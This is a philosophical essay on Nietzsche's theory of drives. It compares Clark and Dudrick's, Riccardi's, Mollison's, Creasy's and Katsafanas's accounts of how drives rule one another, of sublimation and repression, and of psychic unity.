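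One attraction of this normative reading is that it allows a drive's rank to differ from its record of wins. Suppose a man who has given up smoking gives in one evening. The next day, he may feel that the wrong drive won. On Clark and Dudrick's view, the drive that lost still had the right to win, which would explain why he thinks of the evening as a lapse rather than a change of mind.

Clark and Dudrick know that talk of recognition invites the objection that they are treating drives as small people. They reply, following Dennett, that commanding and obeying are simpler than the full agency of a human being. They also compare drives to chimpanzees and wolves. Scientists explain a low-ranking chimpanzee's behavior partly by its rank, not only by its strength, without supposing that it has thoughts about its rank. Clark and Dudrick conclude that drives could form a political order without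 being conscious of it, or conscious at all.

Katsafanas (2013), in a review of the book, thinks that the comparison makes things worse. Ants also live in complex, ordered societies, but nobody supposes that an ant recognizes authority. If scientists do credit chimpanzees with recognizing authority, it is because chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals, and it would be very odd for psychological processes to have the mind of a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee may have no thoughts about politics, but it is still conscious of something, since it gives way because it sees another chimpanzee's menacing posture. Espinas, whose book on animal societies may have influenced Nietzsche here, raises the same problem for Clark and Dudrick. As Riccardi points out, Espinas thought that apes could have ranks only because they communicate thoughts to one another by signs.

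Riccardi also argues that Clark and Dudrick rely on two philosophers, Sellars and Dennett, whose views don't fit together. Followers of Sellars usually reserve the space of reasons for beings with language, which excludes chimpanzees and certainly drives. Dennett does allow us to describe the parts of a person in terms that normally fit only persons, but only because we can then break those parts down into causes, leaving nothing that only reasons could explain.

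Clark and Dudrick's step from politics to reasons is also doubtful. They show that listing which drives are stronger can't explain the order of the drives, and they infer that causes can't explain it. Katsafanas compares such a list to explaining a university by saying that the president is strongest, the dean a bit weaker and the faculty weaker still. That would be a bad explanation, but a better one could still be causal. In a review that shares the title of their book, *The Soul of Nietzsche's Beyond Good and Evil*, Riccardi makes a similar point about the phrase "will to power". Nietzsche's word for power is *Macht*, a political term, rather than *Kraft*, which is closer to "force". So he did mean more than brute strength, but a sophisticated psychological mechanism would also be more than that.

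Clark and Dudrick could weaken their view and say that a drive "recognizes" another when it gives way without a trial of strength, as a chimpanzee may step aside for a smaller one of higher rank. Even a quite simple drive could do that, and rank would still differ from strength. But they would have to drop the claim that causes can't explain the order of the drives. If they say instead that only the whole person recognizes which drive has the right to win, they avoid the fallacy but don't explain how one drive rules another.

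### Rule as a standing power

Riccardi's own reading takes its idea of authority from David Hume. *A Treatise of Human Nature* defines a master as someone who, through force or agreement, "has a power of directing in certain particulars the actions of another". This definition doesn't mention rights or require the master to be giving orders. He is still the master when he is asleep, and he may be master in some matters and not in others. On Riccardi's reading, a drive rules another if it has a lasting power to control what the other does in certain circumstances. A drive can keep this power while it isn't using it, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf.

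Political language doesn't count against this reading. Hume compares the soul to a republic whose members are joined by ties of government and subordination, and he takes those ties to be causal. When Georg Schneider says that the strongest drive gains "dominance" over the others, he means only that it causes the action, which is good evidence of how psychologists of the time used the word.

Riccardi describes two mechanisms by which one drive can have power over another. He takes the first from the Nietzsche scholar Ken Gemes, who imagines someone coming across a moderately large animal. His drive to nourishment disposes him to treat the animal as food, and his drive for survival disposes him to treat it as a danger. Acting on either drive requires his eyes and his ability to plan. He works out the quickest route to the animal if the drive to nourishment is stronger, or the quickest way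 to escape if the drive for survival is. He can't do both at once, so while one drive engages these capacities, the other can't, and neither drive has to notice the other or decide to hold it back.

Nietzsche describes an extreme case in section 347 of *The Gay Science*, where he calls fanaticism a kind of hypnosis of the senses and intellect for the benefit of a single point of view. Riccardi takes this to mean that one drive has taken over the fanatic's whole cognitive system. Unlike the encounter with the animal, the fanatic's condition lasts, so competition for attention can produce something closer to rule than to a single victory.

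But in Gemes's example the stronger drive wins because it is stronger. If that were the whole mechanism, rank would just be strength, and Clark and Dudrick could fairly object that the causal reading doesn't distinguish the two. Timing may matter too. In section 268 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says that the rank order of a soul's values depends on which group of sensations wakes up first, begins to speak and gives commands. Someone who is already looking for a way out probably won't notice how good the animal would taste, so a drive that becomes active first might beat a somewhat stronger one.

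Riccardi uses that passage to introduce the other mechanism, which works through affects. Drives cause feelings, and a feeling can make it easier or harder for another drive to express itself. His main evidence is section 45 of "Skirmishes of an Untimely Man" in *Twilight of the Idols*, where Nietzsche describes the criminal as a strong person whom unfavorable conditions have made ill. Society condemns what this man does best and most likes to do. Because he can do it only in secret and it keeps bringing him danger and persecution, his liveliest drives become fused with suspicion, fear and dishonor. Whenever one of those drives becomes active, these bad feelings come with it and hold him back. In time his feelings turn against his own instincts, and Riccardi adds that he comes to experience these drives as foreign.

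This passage is good evidence that affects can block drives. It is weaker evidence that one drive can use an affect to block another, because society, rather than another drive, attaches the fear to the criminal's drive. Section 109 of *Daybreak* provides some of the missing evidence. One method Nietzsche lists there for mastering a drive is to connect its satisfaction with a painful thought until the idea of satisfying it becomes painful too. Nietzsche thinks the wish to master a drive comes from a rival drive, so the two passages together support Riccardi's view that one drive can arouse a painful feeling that keeps another from acting.

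Riccardi concludes that a drive stays dominant by regularly causing or "recruiting" affects that act on rival drives. A drive can recruit an affect through learning, without choosing it as a small person would. Suppose the man who gave up smoking wants his daughter's respect, and she once caught him with a cigarette. Now when he reaches for the packet, he thinks of her, feels ashamed, and wants the cigarette less. The shame serves his drive for her respect, though nothing inside him chose it for that purpose.

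### How a weaker drive can win

An example with made-up numbers shows how ruling differs from being strong, though Nietzsche himself gives no numbers. Suppose drive A pulls a person toward its activity with a strength of 4, and drive B pulls the other way with a strength of 6. If nothing else happens, B wins. Now suppose A also arouses an affect, such as shame, that halves B's pull to 3. A then wins, although it is no stronger than before.

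A wins whenever the affect takes away more than a third of B's pull, because that brings B's pull from 6 to below A's 4. The affect doesn't have to cut it exactly in half.

A third drive, C, has a strength of 7 and doesn't change B's strength of 6. C prevails when the two conflict, but if C drops to 5 for a while, B prevails. Although C is the strongest of the three drives, A comes closer to ruling B, provided that A can arouse the affect whenever B becomes active.

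A drive that rules another in this way can sometimes lose to it. If B's pull rises to 10 one evening, half of it is 5, and B wins by 5 to 4. A still rules B if the affect continues to work when B's pull is at its usual strength. So Riccardi can also explain the smoker's lapse. The drive that lost normally prevails, and if it is active again in the morning, it will make the cigarette look like a mistake. This case therefore does little to support Clark and Dudrick's reading unless they can show that the man's regret involves more than that.

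If we count A's power to arouse the affect as part of its strength, then A was stronger than B all along. But "the strongest drive wins" is then true by definition and doesn't explain why A wins. To explain that, we would still need to know about the affect.

The source of the affect also matters. If other people had attached the shame to B, as they did in the criminal's case, the score would still be 4 to 3, but A would have prevailed only by luck. Even if A does arouse the affect, the numerical example shows only that A can stop B, which is less than directing it. Katsafanas, who also defends a causal account, expects more of a dominant drive. A dominant drive for knowledge, for example, would redirect other drives and shape how a person deliberates and conceives of his surroundings.

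### A reading based on Leibniz

Mollison (2023), in *A Leibniz-Informed Approach to Nietzsche's Drive Psychology*, agrees that the Humean reading avoids treating drives as small people, but thinks it leaves out values. Nietzsche uses drives to explain why people value what they do, and Mollison can't see how mere differences in causal power could produce values, since values concern what a person ought to do. He argues that anyone who derives an "ought" from such facts commits the naturalistic fallacy. The alternative is to deny that there are any real values, as Nietzsche does on Brian Leiter's reading, but then Nietzsche's attack on Christian morality would merely express his taste.

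This objection seems to confuse explaining a value with justifying it. A psychologist can explain why someone values honesty without showing that honesty is good, and so without deriving an "ought" from anything. Mollison replies that plain facts are too different in kind from values to explain them, even if people only project values onto the world. But causes are often very different from their effects, as when alcohol makes people cheerful.

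Mollison's doubts about affects are more convincing. Like Katsafanas, he points to the alcoholic who craves drink without valuing it, and infers that values can't simply be affects. An affect also registers whether things are going well or badly for the drive that caused it, so it is hardly a neutral fact. These points count against reducing values to affects, but they don't refute Riccardi's account of rule, because shame can keep a man from smoking whatever the right theory of value is.

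Mollison takes his alternative from Leibniz, which is surprising because Riccardi had treated Leibniz's influence as the source of the problem. Leibniz thought that the world consists of monads, simple substances that have perceptions and appetites, most of them unconscious. An appetite is a tendency to pass from one perception to another. Nietzsche rejected both these substances and the God who was supposed to have created them, and the historian Robin Small thinks it quite possible that he never read Leibniz. But in section 357 of *The Gay Science* he praises Leibniz's "incomparable insight" that consciousness is only one state of mental life. Mollison keeps the perceptions and appetites but drops the substances and God, and he says that what remains looks very much like Nietzsche's drives.

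Mollison also borrows Leibniz's view that the same event can have two correct explanations. Leibniz noted that one can work out how light bends by supposing that it takes the easiest path, as though it had a goal, and he saw no conflict between this and a mechanical explanation. Seen from outside, bodies move because other things act on them, while seen from inside, an action happens for the sake of an end. Mollison applies this to drives, which are ranked from outside by what they can cause, as Riccardi holds, and from inside by their aims. Because a drive can succeed or fail at its aim, it already contains a standard of better and worse, although a much simpler one than a person's considered values. Mollison therefore treats normativity as a matter of degree, whereas both rival readings separate reasons sharply from causes.

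For Leibniz, one monad dominates another when its perceptions become clearer as the other's become more confused, and when its appetite explains the other's changes better than the other's own appetite does. In Mollison's version, a ruling drive can either overpower another drive, so that the other perceives the ruling drive's end more clearly than its own, or incorporate it, so that the other's appetite works toward the ruling drive's end.

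Mollison argues that none of this makes a drive a person. By "perception" he means only a relation that preserves information. Amoebas adjust their behavior to their surroundings, and plants put some needs before others. The explanation isn't circular either, because a drive's appetite differs from the person's. A man with an aggressive drive doesn't always want a fight, since other drives may overpower it. In reply to Riccardi's complaint about purposes, Mollison points out that Nietzsche can hold that drives have aims while denying that nature as a whole has a purpose and that consciousness sets the aims of our actions. Riccardi himself defines drives as dispositions toward goal-directed behavior. Mollison is right about this, and Wotling could use the same reply.

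His account of overpowering is less clear. Take a man who has been insulted and keeps quiet because he fears disgrace. It would be strange to say that his anger perceives his good name more clearly than the man who insulted him. His anger is still directed at that man, which is why keeping quiet is so hard. If we say instead that he attends to the disapproving faces around him, and that less of the insult reaches his anger, we are describing the competition for attention that Gemes described, and Riccardi's mechanism explains his silence. It is also hard to say who occupies the inside perspective, since Nietzsche thinks that people can't observe most of their drives.

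Mollison says he isn't convinced Nietzsche had a fully developed theory of how drives come to be ranked and produce values. He proposes that when a drive has incorporated its rivals for long enough, the feelings associated with it become habitual, and the person has them even when the drive isn't in charge. He calls this account of values exceedingly tentative. A scholar whose curiosity has long made use of his ambition and love of argument might come to value truth in this way, and still value it on days when nothing makes him curious.

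## When do ruling and subordinate drives make one self?

The scholar whose curiosity makes use of his ambition and love of argument picks problems that could make his name, and he looks forward to defending his answers. A second scholar is equally hardworking and ambitious, but he thinks ambition is unworthy of a scholar. Whenever he catches himself wanting a prize, he feels ashamed and goes back to his books. Curiosity rules in both men year after year, but only the first man's ambition helps his work. The two don't seem equally unified, which suggests that having a ruling drive isn't enough to make someone a single self.

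Commentators who hold the predominance model say that a person is unified when one drive or set of drives rules and organizes the rest. Richardson (1996), in *Nietzsche's system*, describes persons as synthetic wills, each one will made out of many. On his definition, drive A rules drive B insofar as it has turned B toward A's end, so that B takes part in A's activity. Riccardi requires only that A have a lasting power to control B. The second scholar's curiosity has that power over his ambition but hasn't put it to any use, so it rules his ambition on Riccardi's definition but not on Richardson's.

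Gemes (2009), in *Freud and Nietzsche on sublimation*, distinguishes sublimation from repression. In sublimation, the ruling drive turns another drive to its own end while letting it continue to express itself. In repression, the ruling drive blocks the other drive's expression, but the blocked drive remains. Gemes holds that sublimation integrates a self and that repression splits it. He thinks Nietzsche's account makes clear how a sublimation differs from a pathological symptom, which Freud never did. The drive behind a symptom stays split off from the person's other drives, whereas a sublimated drive works with them.

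In its strongest form, the model is that a person is one self to the extent that his other drives serve his ruling drive by carrying on their own activities. This explains why a unified person gets so much done, without requiring him to be simple. It also doesn't require anything besides the drives to organize them. *Nietzsche on the necessity of repression* (Pearson, 2018) points out that Walter Kaufmann thought reason organized the impulses, whereas Gemes thinks the drives can sublimate one another without it.

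Nietzsche comes closest to stating the model in his notebooks. In a note from 1888, he calls a conflict of passions very unhealthy "unless a passion finally becomes master", and in another from that year he traces weakness of will to a lack of coordination among the drives. His books also give the model some support. In the speech where Zarathustra calls people with a single virtue lucky, he says that his listener once had passions and called them evil, but then planted his highest goal in their heart, and they became his virtues. Zarathustra compares them to wild dogs in a cellar that turned into birds and singers. This is a fair picture of sublimation, though Zarathustra doesn't say that the highest goal belongs to a drive.

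### Four arrangements of the drives

In his last books, Nietzsche often uses the French word *décadence* for a failure of this kind of organization. He had read the French writer Paul Bourget, who thought that a healthy society needs a central principle to unite its various forces, and the physician Charles Féré, who equated degeneration with weakness of the will. Nietzsche also applies the word to whatever he dislikes. But Creasy (2024), in *Nietzschean Decadence as Psychic Disunity*, argues that when he calls a person decadent, he usually means that the person's drives do not form a coherent whole. She distinguishes three ways this can happen, all of which contrast with sublimation.

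In anarchy, no drive rules for long and the drives have little to do with one another. The person does whatever he feels like at the moment. Nietzsche's example is the "last man" in the prologue to *Zarathustra*, who has no strong desires, avoids every risk and treats whatever he does as a pastime.

Drives must be stronger to conflict openly. Someone who badly wants both to leave his marriage and to save it may pack his bags and then unpack them, or do nothing for years. Nietzsche writes that the instincts of modern people contradict, disturb and destroy one another.

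Tyranny by repression looks much healthier from outside, because one drive blocks its rivals and the person acts decisively. Creasy still counts it as a form of conflict, since the blocked drives keep their aims and continue to push toward them. The second scholar is a mild case of this tyranny. The other drives contribute to what the ruling drive does only in integration by sublimation, as in the first scholar.

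### How sublimation works

Creasy borrows Bernard Reginster's example of a sophisticated seducer. The man's ruling drive is his sex drive, but he also has a drive to knowledge and an artistic drive. He becomes curious about the woman he is pursuing and takes care over the impression he makes on her. In the terms Katsafanas took from Freud, the sex drive gives the other two drives new objects without changing their aims.

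The subordinate drives also keep their own characters. The seducer really wants to know what the woman is like, and a convenient guess won't satisfy him. He wants his letters to be beautiful as well as effective. If the sex drive had merely used up the energy of the other two, he would have no such standards.

The seduction itself eventually becomes seduction through knowledge and beauty, and Reginster suggests that the man may come to find a conquest without them crude and disappointing. His sex drive still rules, but what satisfies it now depends partly on the drives it rules. For Richardson, a ruling drive that takes in something foreign in this way grows in quality as well as quantity.

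The seducer's ruling drive is hardly noble, which matters for defining sublimation. Gemes writes that the weaker drive serves a "higher aim". Creasy accepts this only if "higher" means "belonging to the more dominant drive", because otherwise it suggests something like Freud's ego standing above the drives. She also rejects his claim that sublimation substitutes a secondary aim for the drive's primary one. Nietzsche tells drives apart by their aims, so substituting a new aim would replace the drive rather than sublimate it.

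Creasy's version fits the seducer well. It fits less well with Nietzsche's own example in a late note, that a person spends the same force in conceiving a work of art as in the sexual act. If the aim of the sex drive is sexual activity, a painter who channels his desire into a landscape isn't pursuing that aim. Either the drive's aim was always something broader, such as closeness to what is beautiful, or the painter is using the drive's energy without pursuing its aim. Gemes's account of substitution describes the second possibility better. Creasy would need the first, which makes the aims of drives rather hard to identify.

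Richardson raises a different difficulty with his example of eating in company. Appetite and sociability shape each other at a dinner party, since people eat more slowly to talk and choose their company partly for the food. He thinks two drives joined this way adjust to each other in proportion to their power, and a drive much weaker than its partner becomes mostly like it. If so, a ruling drive can be too strong for its own good, because the more completely it dominates another drive, the less that drive can add.

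Nietzsche often uses the word *Sublimierung* for something other than the integration Gemes describes. Lichtenstein, in *Nietzsche contra Sublimation*, traces the word to chemistry, where a solid sublimates by turning directly into vapor, so a sublimated drive may be purer or just thinner. In *Human, All Too Human*, Nietzsche says disapprovingly that people now know vanity only in its sublimations and "small doses", and in *Beyond Good and Evil* he calls the Christian European a sublime miscarriage. Lichtenstein also notes that Gemes claims his account matches many of Nietzsche's uses of the word but mentions only two, and admits that one of them doesn't fit. This is a good objection to treating the word as a term of praise in Nietzsche, but it does little to weaken the model, because Lichtenstein agrees that Nietzsche valued this integration, whatever he called it.

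Lichtenstein also says that bringing one drive into line with another isn't enough to make a person coherent. The seducer may have put his curiosity and taste to work in seduction but not his conscience, and still be in conflict with it.

### What repression leaves behind

Drive A, with a pull of 4, represses drive B, with a pull of 6, when it uses shame to hold B's pull down to 3. B itself hasn't become any weaker, so if the shame lapses because the person is drunk, worn out or among strangers, B pulls with its full 6 and wins.

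Under sublimation, A's activity gives B an outlet. Suppose that half of B's pull goes into that activity and the other half still draws the person elsewhere. A's activity then has 4 + 3 = 7 behind it and 3 against it. The opposing pull is the same as under repression, but the lead grows from 1 to 4 and no longer depends on shame.

A can overcome B by redirecting less of B's pull than it would have to block, because each redirected point is subtracted from B and added to A. With A at 4 points and B at 6, A has to block more than 2 points but redirect only slightly more than 1, since redirecting exactly 1 would leave them tied at 5. If all of B's pull went into A's activity, the score would be 10 to 0.

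These sums assume that pulls add up, which Nietzsche never claims. Sublimation can also be undone. If the first scholar's books go unnoticed for long enough, his ambition may take him into university administration, and the pulls will be 6 to 4 again. But sublimation makes B less likely to break away, because B is already being expressed.

Creasy uses Nietzsche's portrayal of Socrates to describe the harm repression does. If Socrates' knowledge drive blocks his sex drive, he will still have sexual feelings, but they will now cause him pain, and his urge to act on them will be frustrated. The sex drive will also keep its own point of view, in which people look desirable, and this view may intrude at any moment. Creasy rejects Reginster's suggestion that a repressed drive loses its point of view. Her account requires the drive to keep it, because otherwise Socrates would have nothing to be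 torn about.

She doesn't think a strong knowledge drive has to be a tyrant. In her view, Socrates's drive became one partly because it sought a kind of truth that one can reach only by being disinterested. Desire can contribute nothing to that search, so the drive blocked it. With a different idea of knowledge, he might have made use of desire.

### Effective people who are not unified

This is how Nietzsche can call some of the most effective people in history decadent. In *Twilight of the Idols*, he writes that Socrates's appetites threatened to tyrannize him, so Socrates made reason an even stronger tyrant. He adds that Socrates and his followers had to be rational, because it was their last resort. Creasy infers that the relentless questioning was more the work of Socrates's rational instinct, acting through him, than his own. Nietzsche also claims that Socrates wanted to die and forced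 Athens to give him the poison. On Creasy's reading, Socrates's reason had been trying to silence his body all along, and the hemlock finally did.

Creasy finds a tyrannical drive akin to vanity in Wagner, the composer who had once been Nietzsche's friend. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche describes an artist who suffers deeply and wants to brand the image of his own torture on everything. Wagner's tyrannical drive made him enormously productive by repressing his sensuality, so his works express a longing for both ecstasy and self-denial. Self-denial prevails in his last opera, *Parsifal* (1882). Nietzsche saw the opera as the collapse of a man who could no longer hold himself together, and wrote that Wagner sank down before the Christian cross.

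The fanatic is a type rather than an individual. Nietzsche thinks fanatics cling to one point of view because they are too weak to direct themselves, and that clinging to it lets them feel what it is like to will something. Jacqueline Scott explains decadence as a decay of values, but Creasy points out that Nietzsche also calls fanatics decadents, even though they hold tightly to their values, sometimes for life. Katsafanas describes the fanatic's devotion as wholehearted. Creasy doubts that it can be, since the fanatic's repressed drives are not devoted to his cause.

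Such people act so consistently that it is hard to tell they are disunified. Wagner's case suggests that they eventually break down. But Socrates was by all accounts calm to the end, and Creasy takes his steadiness as a sign of how badly he needed to silence his instincts. If both collapse and constancy show that a person is divided, the diagnosis is hard to refute. Signs of strain, such as the pain and frustration that repression should cause, would be better evidence, but ancient reports of Socrates contain few such signs.

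*Twilight of the Idols* also supports a rival reading of Socrates. Nietzsche says that Socrates was a great erotic and that he fascinated the Athenians by discovering a new kind of contest, in argument. This suggests that his desire and aggression had gone into philosophy, which would make him a case of sublimation. Creasy takes a similar remark, that Socrates was amorous, to show that his sex drive was still present. It does show that, but it doesn't rule out sublimation, because a sublimated drive is still present.

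The evidence about Wagner is also mixed. Nietzsche doesn't clearly name Wagner's ruling drive, and one of the notes Creasy relies on describes a type of artist without mentioning Wagner. She reports that Nietzsche thought *Parsifal* was a regression, but after hearing its prelude in January 1887, he asked a friend in a letter whether Wagner had ever done anything better. So even in Nietzsche's judgment, repression hadn't ruined Wagner's music.

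Nietzsche contrasts Goethe with all of these people. According to *Twilight*, Goethe "disciplined himself to wholeness", fought against the separation of reason, senses, feeling and will, and could allow himself the whole range of what is natural. In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche says that for Goethe and the Persian poet Hafiz, the balance between animal and angel was one more stimulus to life. Wagner tried to keep the same balance by silencing the animal.

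Goethe, though, is an awkward exemplar for the predominance model. Nietzsche names no ruling drive in the *Twilight* passage, and it isn't obvious what that drive would be in a man who wrote poems and novels, studied plants and colors, and helped govern a duchy. In an 1887 note, Nietzsche says that all of Goethe's forces served a single goal, but he doesn't identify it. Defenders of the model can answer that a set of drives may rule together. They would then have to explain what unites the set, and appealing to a further ruling drive would return them to the problem of identifying one.

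### Removing a drive

A ruling drive might also get rid of its rivals for good. Pearson argues that Nietzsche recommends this more often than the defenders of sublimation admit. He calls this repression too, but a drive that is gone no longer opposes other drives. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche describes people who give style to their characters by adding much second nature and removing part of their first nature. In *Daybreak*, he advises avoiding the occasions that gratify a drive until it withers.

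Nietzsche attacks the church for trying to root out the passions, but Pearson reads him as objecting to people who do this by instinct, without asking whether a desire could be made into something finer, or who attack drives that life depends on, such as the sex drive. On this reading, Nietzsche can still accept the removal of other drives. In *The Antichrist*, he says that philosophers should take a knife to Christian pity.

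The two sides also disagree about a passage in *Twilight* where Nietzsche says that a sensible education would paralyze one system of instincts under iron pressure so that another could become strong and take control. Pearson reads this as a call to remove the first system. Creasy thinks it describes a stage that may come before sublimation, and she can cite a note in which Nietzsche recommends a long tyranny over the affects, after which they regain their freedom and serve us willingly. The note favors her reading, but in the *Twilight* passage Nietzsche also writes of pruning people to make them whole, which suggests permanent removal and so supports Pearson.

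It matters which of these has happened, because a drive whose strength has withered from 6 to 2 can't defeat a drive of strength 4 even when the shame lapses. Yet a withered drive and a repressed one may look the same from outside for years. Pearson concedes that Nietzsche never explains how to tell them apart, and suggests that only drives indispensable to life are bound to return. But unless we can identify those drives beforehand, we can call a drive indispensable only after it has returned.

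Unlike Gemes, Creasy accepts the removal of drives as a route to unity. She doesn't mention that, by her standard, a fanatic whose other drives had all withered would be perfectly unified, because he would have nothing left to repress.

### Must all conflict end?

Creasy's standard for unity is strict. She says that a unified person's drives form a whole "without conflictual-ambivalent remainder", and that only such a person genuinely acts, while everyone else merely behaves. She knows that Socrates went for walks, questioned people and changed his culture, but she thinks that for Nietzsche action is an achievement and that Socrates didn't manage it. She says a genuine agent's action has the person's "whole being" behind it, a phrase she takes from Katsafanas. Katsafanas, though, looks for unity in the relation between drives and reflective thought.

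Hardly anyone would meet this standard. Creasy admits that it is extremely demanding, but Nietzsche himself says that in modern times everyone is somewhat sick. She thinks he regarded decadence as the normal state of people in most ages, at least since they began living in societies. But a theory of agency should also help explain the difference between a man who keeps a promise reluctantly and a man who stumbles down the stairs. If neither man acts, we need another word for what the first one did, which most people would call an action.

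The line is also in an odd place. In the numerical example, a person with 9.9 points behind an activity and 0.1 against it would not be an agent, but someone with 10 and 0 would be, even if they were otherwise identical. It makes more sense to say that unity comes in degrees. Creasy sometimes talks this way herself, saying that most of Nietzsche's decadents become less unified over time. If agency depends on unity, then agency probably comes in degrees too.

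Nietzsche's praise of inner tension is a further difficulty. Creasy quotes section 200 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, on people whose drives are at war, as a description of decadence, but in the same section Nietzsche admires Caesar and Alcibiades for thriving on such a war. In *Twilight*, he writes that fertility requires one "to be rich in contradictions". He also says that joyful people such as Goethe have an unstable equilibrium between animal and angel. Creasy cites this as evidence for sublimation, but an equilibrium is unstable only if some tension remains.

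Gemes sees no real conflict between Nietzsche's ideal of a unified self and his ideal of a self whose drives struggle with one another. Nietzsche models the second on the Greek contest, in which rivals spur each other on. Pearson (2018), in *Nietzsche's Philosophy of Conflict and the Logic of Organisational Struggle*, objects that such a contest needs opponents of roughly equal strength, whereas Nietzsche's early writings describe unified people and cultures in terms of mastery and subordination. Gemes and Pearson could both be right if the contest takes place among the subordinate drives. For example, a painter's love of order may conflict with his love of surprise in every painting, and the conflict probably improves his work as long as neither pulls him away from painting.

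Creasy could therefore relax her demand and rule out only conflict that works against the ruling drive's activity. That would allow for the painter, but perhaps still not for Caesar, who according to Nietzsche had to outwit himself, and so had some drives that worked against him. It seems better to ask how far a person's drives support his main activity, how far they work against it, and how well the arrangement holds when his circumstances change. By these measures the second scholar is fairly unified, though less so than the first, and Caesar may be more unified than either, despite having more to control.

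### Is unity good in itself?

Creasy gives two accounts of why Nietzsche objects to decadence. The simpler one is that unity is one of his ideals and decadence falls short of it. The other is that he values unity mainly for what it makes possible, above all a person's long-term growth in power, meaning the ability to achieve one's aims and overcome resistance. A repressed person may grow for a while, but only as long as the tyrannical drive stays in control.

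The second account explains more of what Nietzsche says, including what he says about himself. In *Ecce Homo*, he admits he was a decadent but says he was also the opposite. Creasy makes sense of this by distinguishing decadence, a person's state at a given time, from degeneration, a decline over time. Nietzsche claims to have had bouts of decadence but never to have degenerated. In *The Case of Wagner*, he is grateful for his decadence because fighting it taught him self-discipline. If disunity were simply bad, he would have had less reason to be grateful for having had it.

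Nietzsche does not admire everyone who is unified. A person with few drives, none of them strong, can easily harmonize them. The people in section 200 of *Beyond Good and Evil* who long for rest want this kind of harmony, which Nietzsche has little respect for. In section 212, he places human greatness in range and multiplicity together with wholeness. He therefore admires Goethe but would not be impressed by the withered fanatic, however unified.

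The kind of unity Nietzsche prizes takes many strong drives, which won't fit together at first, so a person may have to go through a good deal of conflict to reach it. Creasy concludes that decadence is worth affirming only when it has ended and has left the person stronger. Decadence also makes that outcome less likely. Nietzsche credits his own recovery to a sure instinct for the right remedies, but she thinks luck may be the more likely explanation.

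## Is unity a relation among the drives at all?

Creasy and Gemes disagree about how much conflict a unified person can have, but both take unity to be a relation among the person's drives. In the abstract of his 2011 paper *The Concept of Unified Agency in Nietzsche, Plato, and Schiller*, listed on PhilArchive, Katsafanas names three claims that commentators had come to agree on: Nietzsche's idea of unity is an analysis of freedom, unity is a relation among a person's drives, and a person has it when one drive predominates and imposes order on the others. He rejects all three. In that paper and in *The Nietzschean Self* (2016), he argues that unity is a relation between a person's drives and reflective thought, and that it distinguishes acting from merely behaving.

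### Approval that survives the facts

On Katsafanas's account, a person is unified in doing something if he approves of doing it and would not stop approving if he learned more about the motives behind it. Stability alone isn't enough. A man who bites his nails, hates doing so, and would still hate it whatever he learned about the cause has a stable attitude, but nobody would call him unified in biting them.

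Alfano's draft review gives the example of a professor who teaches logic well and is proud of it. Without knowing it, she is moved by a resentful wish to rebuke her father, whose political opinions are illogical. She is unified if she would be just as proud after learning this, but already disunified if learning it would spoil her pride, even if she never finds out and her teaching never suffers.

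The condition therefore doesn't require people to know their own motives, which Nietzsche thinks they rarely do. *The Nietzschean precedent for anti-reflective, dialogical agency* compares it with the philosopher John Doris's view that people can exercise agency by expressing their values without realizing it. For Katsafanas, self-knowledge matters more for freedom than for unity. A unified person would still approve of his actions if he knew where they came from, whereas a free person has found out where enough of them came from.

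Alfano points out that Katsafanas wavers between two versions of the condition. The stronger version requires that the person would still approve of his action after learning about its causes, while the weaker requires only that he wouldn't disapprove. Suppose a man learns that he gives to charity mainly because his neighbors do, and he no longer cares whether he gives. He is unified only under the weaker version. That version matches Katsafanas's account of valuing, which also requires only that a person not disapprove, but it is hard to see how someone could be fully behind an action he would be indifferent to if he understood its causes.

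### Where the two accounts disagree

Suppose the professor's resentment comes from an aggressive drive that has ruled her for years. It uses her curiosity and her love of order, so she enjoys hunting for fallacies and writing out a clean proof. It blocks neither drive, and no other drive pulls her away from teaching. On the predominance model she is unified, for the same reason as the sophisticated seducer. That verdict depends on how her drives are arranged now. But Katsafanas would call her disunified if learning about her resentment would make her ashamed of her teaching.

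The disagreement can also go the other way. By Creasy's standard, the scholar who is ashamed of his ambition is divided. But he approves of going back to his books whenever he catches himself wanting a prize. If he learned that his shame came from a father who sneered at prizes, he might conclude that his father was right, and Katsafanas would then count him as unified in his work.

Katsafanas's condition has some advantages over Creasy's demand that no drive be left in conflict with the rest. A man who reluctantly keeps a promise may approve of keeping it, and learning why he was reluctant needn't change his mind. So keeping the promise counts as an action, whereas stumbling down the stairs does not. The condition also helps with people such as Caesar, whom Nietzsche admires although their drives are at war. As Alfano says, their drives can be in some disorder as long as their approval of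 what they do is robust. The condition has more trouble with a man who takes a second slice of cake while thinking that he shouldn't. Katsafanas would have to call this mere behavior, though the man reached for the plate and knew what he was doing.

Alfano suspects that Katsafanas exaggerates the difference between his view and the others. Someone with badly disordered drives will almost certainly act on motives that she disapproves of, or would if she knew about them. This seems right, but the two accounts still aren't equivalent, because a person with well-ordered drives could also fail Katsafanas's test. A defender of the predominance model might answer that the professor couldn't be ashamed unless something in her opposed her resentment, so her drives were less well ordered than they looked. But then we can't tell whether her drives are in order without asking how she would react to the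 truth, which is what Katsafanas thinks we should ask.

The accounts are also partly about different things. The predominance model describes how a person's drives are arranged over years, while Katsafanas's condition applies to one action at a time. The professor might be unified in her teaching and disunified in how she treats her brother. To call a whole person unified, Katsafanas would need to specify how many of her actions must meet the condition and which ones matter most. He also thinks Nietzsche values order among the drives, but as a means to other things.

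### Schiller's three drives

Katsafanas traces his view of unity to the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller (1759–1805), who thought that Kant had set duty too sharply against inclination. In *On Grace and Dignity* (1793), Schiller compares a person whose reason suppresses his feelings to a monarchy that watches its subjects strictly, and a person whose feelings overpower his reason to mob rule. He admires someone whose reason and feelings agree, so that he does his duty gladly. According to Katsafanas, Nietzsche also sees unity as harmony between reflective thought and affect, though not a harmony that serves Kant's moral law.

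Brian Leiter objects that Schiller himself described a unity of drives. Leiter considers the *Letters on the Aesthetic Education of Man* (1795) Schiller's most important work on the subject, but Katsafanas passes over it for brevity. The *Letters* describe a sense drive, a form drive and a play drive. The sense drive ties people to feeling and change. The form drive, Schiller's name for reason at work, seeks law and permanence. The two work together in the play drive, as when someone enjoys something beautiful.

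Leiter is right about the *Letters*, so Schiller is weaker support for Katsafanas than he first appears. But Schiller also gives the predominance model little support, because he wants the sense drive and the form drive to limit each other, with neither ruling. He calls a person whose principles destroy his feelings a barbarian, and one whose feelings overrule his principles a savage. Because the form drive is reason, harmony between the two drives is also harmony between reason and feeling. If reason is itself a drive, both Katsafanas and Leiter can find their view in Schiller.

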